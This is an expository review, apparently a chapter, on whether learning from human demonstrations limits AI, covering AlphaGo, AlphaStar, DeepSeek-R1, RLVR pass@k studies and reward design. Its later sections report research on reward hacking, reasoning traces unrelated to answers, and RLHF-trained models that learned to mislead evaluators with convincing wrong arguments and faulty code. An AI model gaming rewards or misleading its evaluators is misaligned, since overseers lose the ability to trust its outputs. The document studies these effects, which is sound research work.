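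Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It again started from random play, knowing only the rules. In Go, after eight hours of training, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Once fully trained, it won 60 of 100 games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, whose method of evaluating positions drew on decades of human expertise. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played them frequently, so their popularity among humans evidently comes from more than habit.

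### One network, two teachers

Silver and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to the ceiling, though it has received less attention than the matches. They trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from KGS. The objective was nearly the same, but the target π put all its weight on the move the human played. Both networks then played with the same kind of search.

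The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves. It gave the highest probability to the move the professional played in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

A reward for matching professional moves would have ranked AlphaGo Zero below a weaker network trained on human games. Such a reward would have been more useful in the 2016 work on AlphaGo, where small gains in predicting human moves brought large gains in playing strength. The networks in that test were all imperfect copies of human players, so a closer copy was usually a better player. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play instead, and closeness to experts no longer showed which player was stronger.

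A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was much stronger than the smaller one and matched professionals' moves slightly more often, in 51.3% of positions. The program therefore did not improve simply by moving away from human play. An expert's move is often the best one available, so a learner that always avoided expert moves would play badly.

The human-trained network also had to learn from human games how to judge who was winning, which weakens the comparison. To stop it from memorising the results, Silver and colleagues gave that part of the objective only a hundredth of its usual weight. The network's error in predicting the winners of professional games was 0.207, compared with 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero, although one sentence in their paper reverses the order. Some of its losses may therefore have come from misjudging positions and not from copying human moves. Both faults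 came from relying on human games, but the ceiling argument describes only the copying.

### What the match scores leave open

The famous match scores are harder to interpret. The table gives the ratings of the four AlphaGo programs. Fan and Lee are the versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and the AlphaGo Zero rating is for its larger version.

| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
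| AlphaGo Fan | Starting point for RL, and suggestions during search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Starting point for RL, and suggestions during search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting point for RL | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero won its 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee after three days of training. It also had a newer type of network than AlphaGo Lee, and it used a single network for both move selection and evaluation. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by training four network designs on the same set of games. The newer type added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two tasks added about another 600. Design alone could account for much of the gap, so the match can't show how much AlphaGo Lee's human data held it back.

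AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design, RL algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. In January 2017 it played 60 online games against the strongest professionals and won all of them. Starting from human games didn't limit it to the level of the players it learned from, or even to that of the best players alive.

The larger AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, about as expected from its 327-point rating lead. Starting from human play may have left Master with habits that RL never fully removed. But Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and the fast simulated games that earlier versions used, and AlphaGo Zero dropped both. Nobody can tell from the match how much each of these differences contributed. Even if the human start accounted for the whole gap, it left Master with a somewhat lower rating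 that was still far above human level.

### StarCraft needed human games

DeepMind's next major game program, AlphaStar, relied much more heavily on human data. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, with much of the opponent's activity hidden. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

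AlphaStar used human games in three ways. A policy first learned to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded games, and RL started from that policy. Throughout RL, a KL penalty discouraged AlphaStar from moving away from the imitation policy. Part of the time, AlphaStar received a bonus for following a randomly chosen human player's build order, the sequence in which that player made buildings and units. The main reward was still the result of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

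AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official server after imitation alone, and above 99.8% after 44 days of RL. Vinyals and colleagues also tested each use of human data in a simpler setting, with one map and one type of army. In the table's ratings, a player that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
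| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without RL | 936 |
| Starting point for RL | 1,020 |
| Starting point and KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Starting point, KL penalty and build-order bonus | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar was worse than the "Very Easy" opponent. More surprisingly, RL that started from imitation of human games gained only 84 rating points over imitation alone. The largest gain from RL, 380 points, came when Vinyals and colleagues added the penalty for departing from human play. This suggests that the penalty's main effect was not to keep AlphaStar from finding better strategies.

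This is because strategies are hard to discover in StarCraft. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at up to 10²⁶, and a player takes thousands of actions before learning who won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might eventually work better, but the policy's first attempts to build and use them will lose games, so RL discourages further attempts. Human players already know how to use aircraft, and a penalty for abandoning human play keeps the policy using them long enough for RL to improve how it does so.

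The restraint can therefore help a learner find good strategies that its own attempts would rarely reach. The test doesn't show whether the same restraint later holds the learner back. It compares a constant penalty with no penalty, but doesn't include one that fades as the learner improves. A fading penalty helped in Żołna and colleagues' simpler games.

It is also less clear than in Go that AlphaStar found strategies beyond its demonstrators'. Diego Schwimer, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, thought AlphaStar's strategies and style were entirely its own. Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the AlphaStar team, said its play didn't feel superhuman. Both could be right, since a style can be unusual without being beyond human ability. Unlike AlphaGo Master, AlphaStar did not go undefeated against the best players in the world, and a third professional, Grzegorz Komincz, said he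 could still spot weaknesses.

### Which ceiling the games support

The game results support the idea that human play limits how strong a program can become when imitation is its only training signal. AlphaGo's imitation policy, choosing moves without search, had a rating of 1,517. On the same scale, Silver and colleagues rated Pachi, a 2-dan program, at 1,298 and estimated that one amateur rank is worth about 230 points. The policy therefore played at roughly 3 dan, below the 6 to 9 dan players it copied.

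AlphaStar's imitation policy fell even further short of the best players it learned from. Vinyals and colleagues trained it on players rated above 3,500 on the official server, then on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Its own rating averaged 3,699, although training on better players is supposed to raise the level a policy can reach.

These policies learned by predicting moves, and none of the programs trained on a reward inferred from human games. The results are relevant to such rewards only indirectly, through the proof that an ideal critic leads the learner to the same distribution as prediction does. They also don't establish that a learner trained by prediction can never outscore its teachers, since some of Zhang and colleagues' chess models learned only by prediction and outplayed their demonstrators. Neither imitation policy reached its teachers' level, so the results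 can't show what would happen to a learner that reached it and then found something better.

The games are strong evidence that learning from people does not always limit a program to their level. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master both started from human games and went on to beat the best human players. They could do this because RL then trained them to win rather than to imitate people, using search or a large number of games. Human demonstrations may be well worth using when a developer has a reliable outcome reward, and they were indispensable to the method DeepMind tried in StarCraft.

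### What Go provides

Go suits this kind of training unusually well because its exact rules let a program work out the position that will follow from any sequence of moves. Dean notes that a game has about 150 turns, with about 250 possible moves at each. That makes far too many games to search completely, but every line the program does examine could really occur. A language model can also predict exactly what text it will have after adding another word. But if the text is a research plan, the model can't predict exactly what will happen in the laboratory, so a search through possible plans would depend on guesses about the results.

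Go also has a clear winner, although defining one for a computer took some care. Human players end a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and the usual human scoring rules aren't well defined if play stops before the boundaries are settled. So Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position. A rule can also check answers to mathematics problems when the correct answers are known, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model, learned to reason from rewards for correct results without first studying worked solutions. Nobody has such a rule for deciding which of two essays is better. Hassabis distinguishes finding a new strategy in Go, which AlphaGo did, from inventing a game as deep as Go, which he thinks requires something more. A program can test a new strategy by playing it, but the depth of a new game is a matter of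 judgement.

Finally, a Go program can quickly produce its own experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and no person had to supply or judge any of them. Having many games was also important for the earlier AlphaGo. When Silver and colleagues first trained its value network on human games, it memorised their results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When they used 30 million positions from separate games of self-play, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

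Self-play also gives a program an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Even when two players choose their moves at random, one of them wins, so the program can learn from the first game onward. A language model that writes random answers to a hard problem may never get one right. It could write two essays to be judged against each other, but something would have to choose the winner. If a critic trained on experts' essays does the judging, the better essay may lose because it is unlike them.

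## Reasoning models rewarded for correct results

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a language model's answer or run its code, which provides something like the clear win or loss in Go. If experts limit a model only through its reward, a model rewarded for correct answers should be able to depart from their methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the best-known attempt to test this, using two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero learned to reason from a reward for correct results, with no worked solutions after pretraining, while R1 also learned from demonstrations.

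### DeepSeek's experiment without demonstrations

Guo and colleagues skipped human reasoning traces because they thought a model that copied them would have its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and couldn't explore better ways of reasoning that people don't use. They also objected that people's written solutions often leave out the points where the writer checked a step or changed course, so a model that copies them doesn't learn to do either.

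R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. It wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program gave each attempt one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Guo and colleagues didn't use a learned reward model, because they had found that policies learn to exploit one during long training. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

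A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Leaving aside the reward for layout, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. All correct attempts get the same A, whatever method they use. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

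Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's traces grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, though no demonstration in post-training had taught it to do so. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, at points where the model broke off to reconsider a step.

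However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which its reward didn't cover. DeepSeek therefore brought demonstrations back for R1, first training the base model by SFT on examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Guo and colleagues put the number of examples in the thousands, far below the 100,000 in Lambert's account. Next came RL on correct results, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. A second round of SFT combined the model's own best answers with general material, for a total of about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A final round of RL added learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps,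 because the policy started to exploit them if training went on for longer.

The table compares R1-Zero with R1 at three stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | R1 after first RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
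| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

These scores don't settle whether human-style demonstrations hold a model back. The final R1 was slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and much better at programming and general requests, but it was nine points behind on the Chinese olympiad and four behind on graduate-level science. The demonstrations might explain the lower scores, but so might the reward for keeping to one language or the training on other tasks.

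R1-Zero's traces also may not show the strategies it actually used. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut its traces short at successive points and measured how much its answer changed. After RL with an outcome reward, the answer depended less on the trace in 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the trace ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. A small amount of SFT on good traces before RL made the answers depend more on the reasoning. An outcome reward therefore lets a model find new strategies, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing reasoning that has little to do with its answer.

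### Measuring what a model can solve

R1-Zero's higher score could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or only that it became more reliable on problems its base model could sometimes solve. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

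pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
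| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as likely as the untrained model to be right on a single attempt, but the untrained model does better when each gets nine or more attempts.

In practice, p is unknown, so *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates pass@k by generating n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one.

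When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also tested the models on programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

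Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, regardless of the method used. If a model already adds the numbers from 1 to 100 correctly by keeping a running total, discovering the pairing method would not raise its pass@k. Its pass@k could also rise without a new strategy, if it solved a new problem by making fewer mistakes with an old method. So pass@k tests the strategy ceiling only indirectly, although most of the debate about outcome rewards relies on it.

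### Do trained models solve more problems?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is RL with an outcome reward from a verifier. They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In nearly every comparison, the trained model solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the starting model solved more when each had many. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

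| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two models also solved mostly the same problems. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In one stretch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, those solutions were among the ones it was most likely to write.

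Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods make models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but don't give them new ways to reason. Their paper was runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. In their talk there, they reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model close to the best of its time.

Imitation, by contrast, extended what models could solve. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a model trained by SFT on R1's reasoning traces solved more problems than its base model at every k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made a closer comparison by training one copy of a model with SFT and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same mathematics problems. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%,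 the starting model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. SFT matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while DAPO fell below it on four.

This finding is compatible with the ceiling argument, which is about learners that have caught up with their teachers. A weak learner can still gain a lot from copying a strong one. But the finding does show that removing demonstrations doesn't guarantee new strategies, and that demonstrations can be a good source of strategies new to the learner.

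### Longer training

Yue and colleagues might not have trained their models for long enough. In ProRL (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a more recent version of the model, so that the penalty didn't permanently tie the model to its starting point. They reported that the trained model went beyond the starting model's abilities, notably on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

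Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. For each problem, they recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither ever produced a correct answer. They did the same for several larger models.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
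| ProRL, second version (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Luck will have produced some of the changes, because a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses.

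The effect varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, so the limit isn't absolute.

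ProRL also started from a model that had already learned from R1's reasoning traces, which gave it strategies R1 had developed through RL. Wu and colleagues' comparison shows that further RL added little to these strategies, but it is weaker evidence of how much RL could add to a model that has only learned to predict text.

### Problems the starting model never solves

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer case of expansion. They created DELTA, a set of programming problems, some of them based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

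On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. If its average chance of success had been even one in 1,000, about 13 of those 12,800 attempts would have worked. Training it with ordinary GRPO also failed, because every attempt earned the same reward of zero.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, rewarding the model for the share of a puzzle's tests that its program passed. After this stage, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but that gave the model some successes to learn from. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

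Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a complete solution to any puzzle in a harder family from the same game. Training on easier puzzles first could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Puzzles about matching patterns of colours prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model could go beyond the kinds of solution it had practised. They trained it to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with one complication at a time, such as a rotating container or gravity. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, compared with almost none before training. They attribute this to the way code can combine separate modules, which doesn't require a new idea. The model's success rate stayed near zero on problems that required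 a qualitatively different solution, such as those where the ball's starting position made it repeat its path forever.

Of these results, the last comes closest to testing the strategy ceiling. After RL, the model could carry out a procedure that it couldn't before and combine familiar procedures in new ways, but it didn't find a new kind of solution. The model was small, however, and larger ones start with many more ideas to combine.

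### The dispute in 2026

Research in 2026 suggests that RLVR lets a model solve some new problems but makes it lose the ability to solve others, and that the balance depends on how the training is done. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while a 7-billion-parameter model trained. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number later stopped being solvable. Overall pass@256 fell, which hid the gains. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

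Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training that continues after a problem is effectively solved. Their model made eight attempts at each training problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about one in eight, and at that rate the model is practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

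When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the starting model's. They used a version of RL that penalises wrong attempts even when every attempt at a problem fails. This makes the model's usual mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for approaches it has seldom tried. A refined version raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more of the test's 30 problems. On three other benchmarks, it roughly matched the starting model and still beat standard training.

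*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that most of the benefit of its own method comes from keeping the model able to solve problems it could solve before training. Its experiments covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. It argues that getting a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before requires something more, such as demonstrations from a stronger model, a curriculum, search or tools. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, which starts the model on problems it sometimes solves.

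Most of these experiments used small models, but in *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the early stage "discovery" and the later one "sharpening", and suggest that earlier researchers disagreed because each had found part of this sequence. The trillion-parameter model also scored much higher than a version with 104 billion parameters, reaching 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after the first stage of RL, compared with 71.2%.

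Two papers from November 2026 examine models' internal representations. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that RLVR leaves these representations largely unchanged, so the model mostly relies on features it learned in pretraining. Training on hard problems can still extend what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget easier ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reports that RLVR changes which outputs a model tends to produce without reshaping how it represents errors in arithmetic. Both findings support the view that RL mainly draws on what is already in the model. They don't rule out new behaviour, since a small internal change can make a very rare solution common.

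### A limit from pretraining

All these results involve a limit, but it is not the one in the ceiling argument. With a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by exp(1/β) before rescaling. A success rate of p under the reference policy therefore becomes

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 0.05, if the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it 99.8% of the time. The formula doesn't involve an expert. In theory, an outcome reward can make a model reliable at almost anything it has even a tiny chance of doing.

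But training can only reinforce successes that occur. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, making 16 attempts per visit, would have to visit the problem about 62,500 times to expect a single success. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible. Many, however, are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of attempts.

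The limit from pretraining only makes a better strategy hard to find the first time. Once the model has found it, an outcome reward reinforces it. An ideal critic trained on expert demonstrations instead penalises the strategy as soon as the model uses it more than the experts do. More attempts, partial credit, a curriculum or search can therefore help a model find a better strategy, but none of them would help it keep one that its reward penalises.

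Outcome rewards can still preserve human habits. If keeping a running total and pairing the numbers both always give the right answer, the best policy uses each method as often as the reference policy does. It uses pairing more than the reference policy does only if pairing succeeds more often than keeping a running total.

Pretraining matters so much because language offers far more possibilities than Go. Go has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, while a model that chooses from 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, almost all of them nonsense. Yue and colleagues call pretraining a double-edged sword because it makes success possible but also keeps the model close to what it already tends to write.

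Romero (2025), in *AI Is Learning to Reason. Humans May Be Holding It Back*, presents R1-Zero as a successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. R1-Zero's reward used no demonstrations, but the comparison leaves out the many that the model had already learned from in pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

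Traces of this remain after RL. Tang and colleagues post-trained their model without human demonstrations, yet it sometimes wrote that it might be having a "brain fart" or that it would "wing it". They suspect it picked up these phrases from internet forums during pretraining.

Tang and colleagues go further and call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" that RL cannot exceed. Their experiments don't establish this, because none of them removed a piece of knowledge from pretraining to test whether RL could recover it. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles count against a strict version of the claim, since the model mastered a family of problems in a language that didn't exist when it was pretrained. But the instructions explained that language, and the model already knew a lot about programs and patterns. Their result suggests that a model is limited by what it can build from its existing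 knowledge, rather than by the solutions it has seen.

### Discoveries on open problems

Benchmark problems have known answers, so a model that solves one may be using a solution experts already know. In 2025 Romero described an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 solved a problem that its author, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had thought far beyond existing models. Litt judged that o3 had apparently followed his official solution. The problem was hard for people because it relied on four obscure facts, which a model trained on much of the internet is likely to have learned. Litt considered this kind of work part of the roughly 90% of mathematical research that is "routine", and thought it less clear how to train a model to produce new ideas.

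Open problems are a stricter test, because a model can't have read a complete solution. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. A second program scores each new version, and the system then makes further changes to the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied recursively. Anyone can check the result by working through the algebra.

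AlphaEvolve's score guides the search and doesn't retrain the language model, so its results are little evidence of what an outcome reward teaches a model. They do show how a system can get past the limit on sampling, because many small changes, each likely enough to turn up, can add up to an improvement that the model would almost never write in one attempt. In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues suggested this kind of exploration as one possible way past the limits they had found. AlphaEvolve also shows why pass@k at large k matters in practice. A system that makes thousands of attempts and can check them all needs only one to succeed, so training that removes rare solutions may make the model worse at discovery even as its single answers improve.

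AlphaEvolve's matrix method is evidence that a system pretrained on human text can find things people haven't worked out. But the method may not be new in the sense Litt had in mind. Although specialists didn't find it for decades, it may combine techniques they knew in a way none of them had tried.

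## When experts cannot produce or recognise the better solution

AlphaEvolve's matrix method was new to specialists, but any of them can confirm it by doing the algebra. Other good solutions are harder to confirm. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recall that AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder. How a reward treats a better solution can therefore depend on what experts are able to do with it:

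- They can demonstrate it, as anyone who knows the pairing trick can for the numbers from 1 to 100.
- They can recognise it but not produce it, as with AlphaEvolve's method.
- They can do neither, as with move 37 on the day, or a research plan whose value is unclear until somebody runs the experiments.

An imitation-derived reward uses only what experts produce, while an approval reward depends on which of the learner's attempts they recognise as good. The approval reward is either the experts' verdict on an attempt or a model's prediction of that verdict, as in RLHF. The table compares both rewards with an outcome reward, assuming that the imitation-derived reward scores the reasoning and that the outcome reward comes from a sound verifier.

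| What experts can do | Learner's solution | Imitation-derived reward | Approval reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate a good solution | Correct but unfamiliar | Low | High, after a check | High |
| | Persuasive but wrong | High if the critic misses the error | Low, after a check | Low |
| Recognise it but not produce it | Correct but unfamiliar | Low | High | High |
| | Persuasive but wrong | High if the critic misses the error | High if the experts miss the error | Low |
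| Neither | Correct but unfamiliar | Low | Low | High |
| | Persuasive but wrong | Often high | Often high | Low |

### When experts can demonstrate a good solution

Experts have had proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* for centuries. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove each proposition from the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions, without access to the human proofs. An automated judge compared the models' proofs with those in Heath's English translation.

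The judge found no errors in the proofs by the two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra took a genuinely different route from the human proof in 161 cases, about 35%, and cited exactly the same earlier results in only nine. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route in 34 cases and cited the same results in 28. Rewarding a model for citing what the human proof cites would therefore lower the score of nearly all these proofs, whereas a verifier would pass every correct one. The penalty does little harm here, because a learner that copied the human proofs would also produce correct proofs.

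An approval reward should work well on such problems, since an expert with enough time can follow an unfamiliar route. In three runs of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the automated judge reported errors in 29 of 1,395 proofs. Two human experts reviewed all 29 and found three correct.

When a reward is derived from imitation, a wrong solution can score highly if its wording stays close to the expert's. On the adding problem, for example, step similarity gives a wrong subtotal a higher score than a correct first step that pairs the numbers.

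### When experts can recognise it but not produce it

When experts can recognise a better solution but can't produce it, an imitation-derived reward leaves out some of what they know. Their demonstrations don't contain the solution, so an ideal critic penalises it, even though the experts would welcome it if they saw it. An approval reward limits the AI to what experts can recognise, rather than to what they can produce.

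Training on expert approval also rewards every wrong solution that experts approve by mistake. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hard problems, and experts approve 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Its average approval is 36%. If it learns to solve 15% of the problems, its approval rises to 39%. If it still solves only 10% but makes its wrong solutions convincing enough that experts approve 48% of them, its approval rises to 52%. Training on approval therefore favours making wrong solutions more convincing on problems the model finds hard, even though these experts are good at recognising a correct solution. A reward based on outcomes would not increase when wrong solutions became more convincing.

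### When experts can do neither

If experts mistake a brilliant move for a blunder, approval rewards and imitation-derived rewards will both penalise it. Both may give a higher score to a wrong solution in a familiar style.

An outcome reward is still correct if the verifier is sound, but people can no longer check it themselves. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when an agent earns a high reward with a strategy nobody understands, the strategy may be a good one that people never discovered, or it may be a bad one and the reward wrong in that unfamiliar situation. In Go, the rules determine which is true, but somebody has to carry out a research plan to find out whether it is good.

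### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers and hid those answers from the evaluators. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

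Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the arguments. They could read the passage, but had only three minutes for about 5,000 tokens of text. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives percentages before and after training.

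| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

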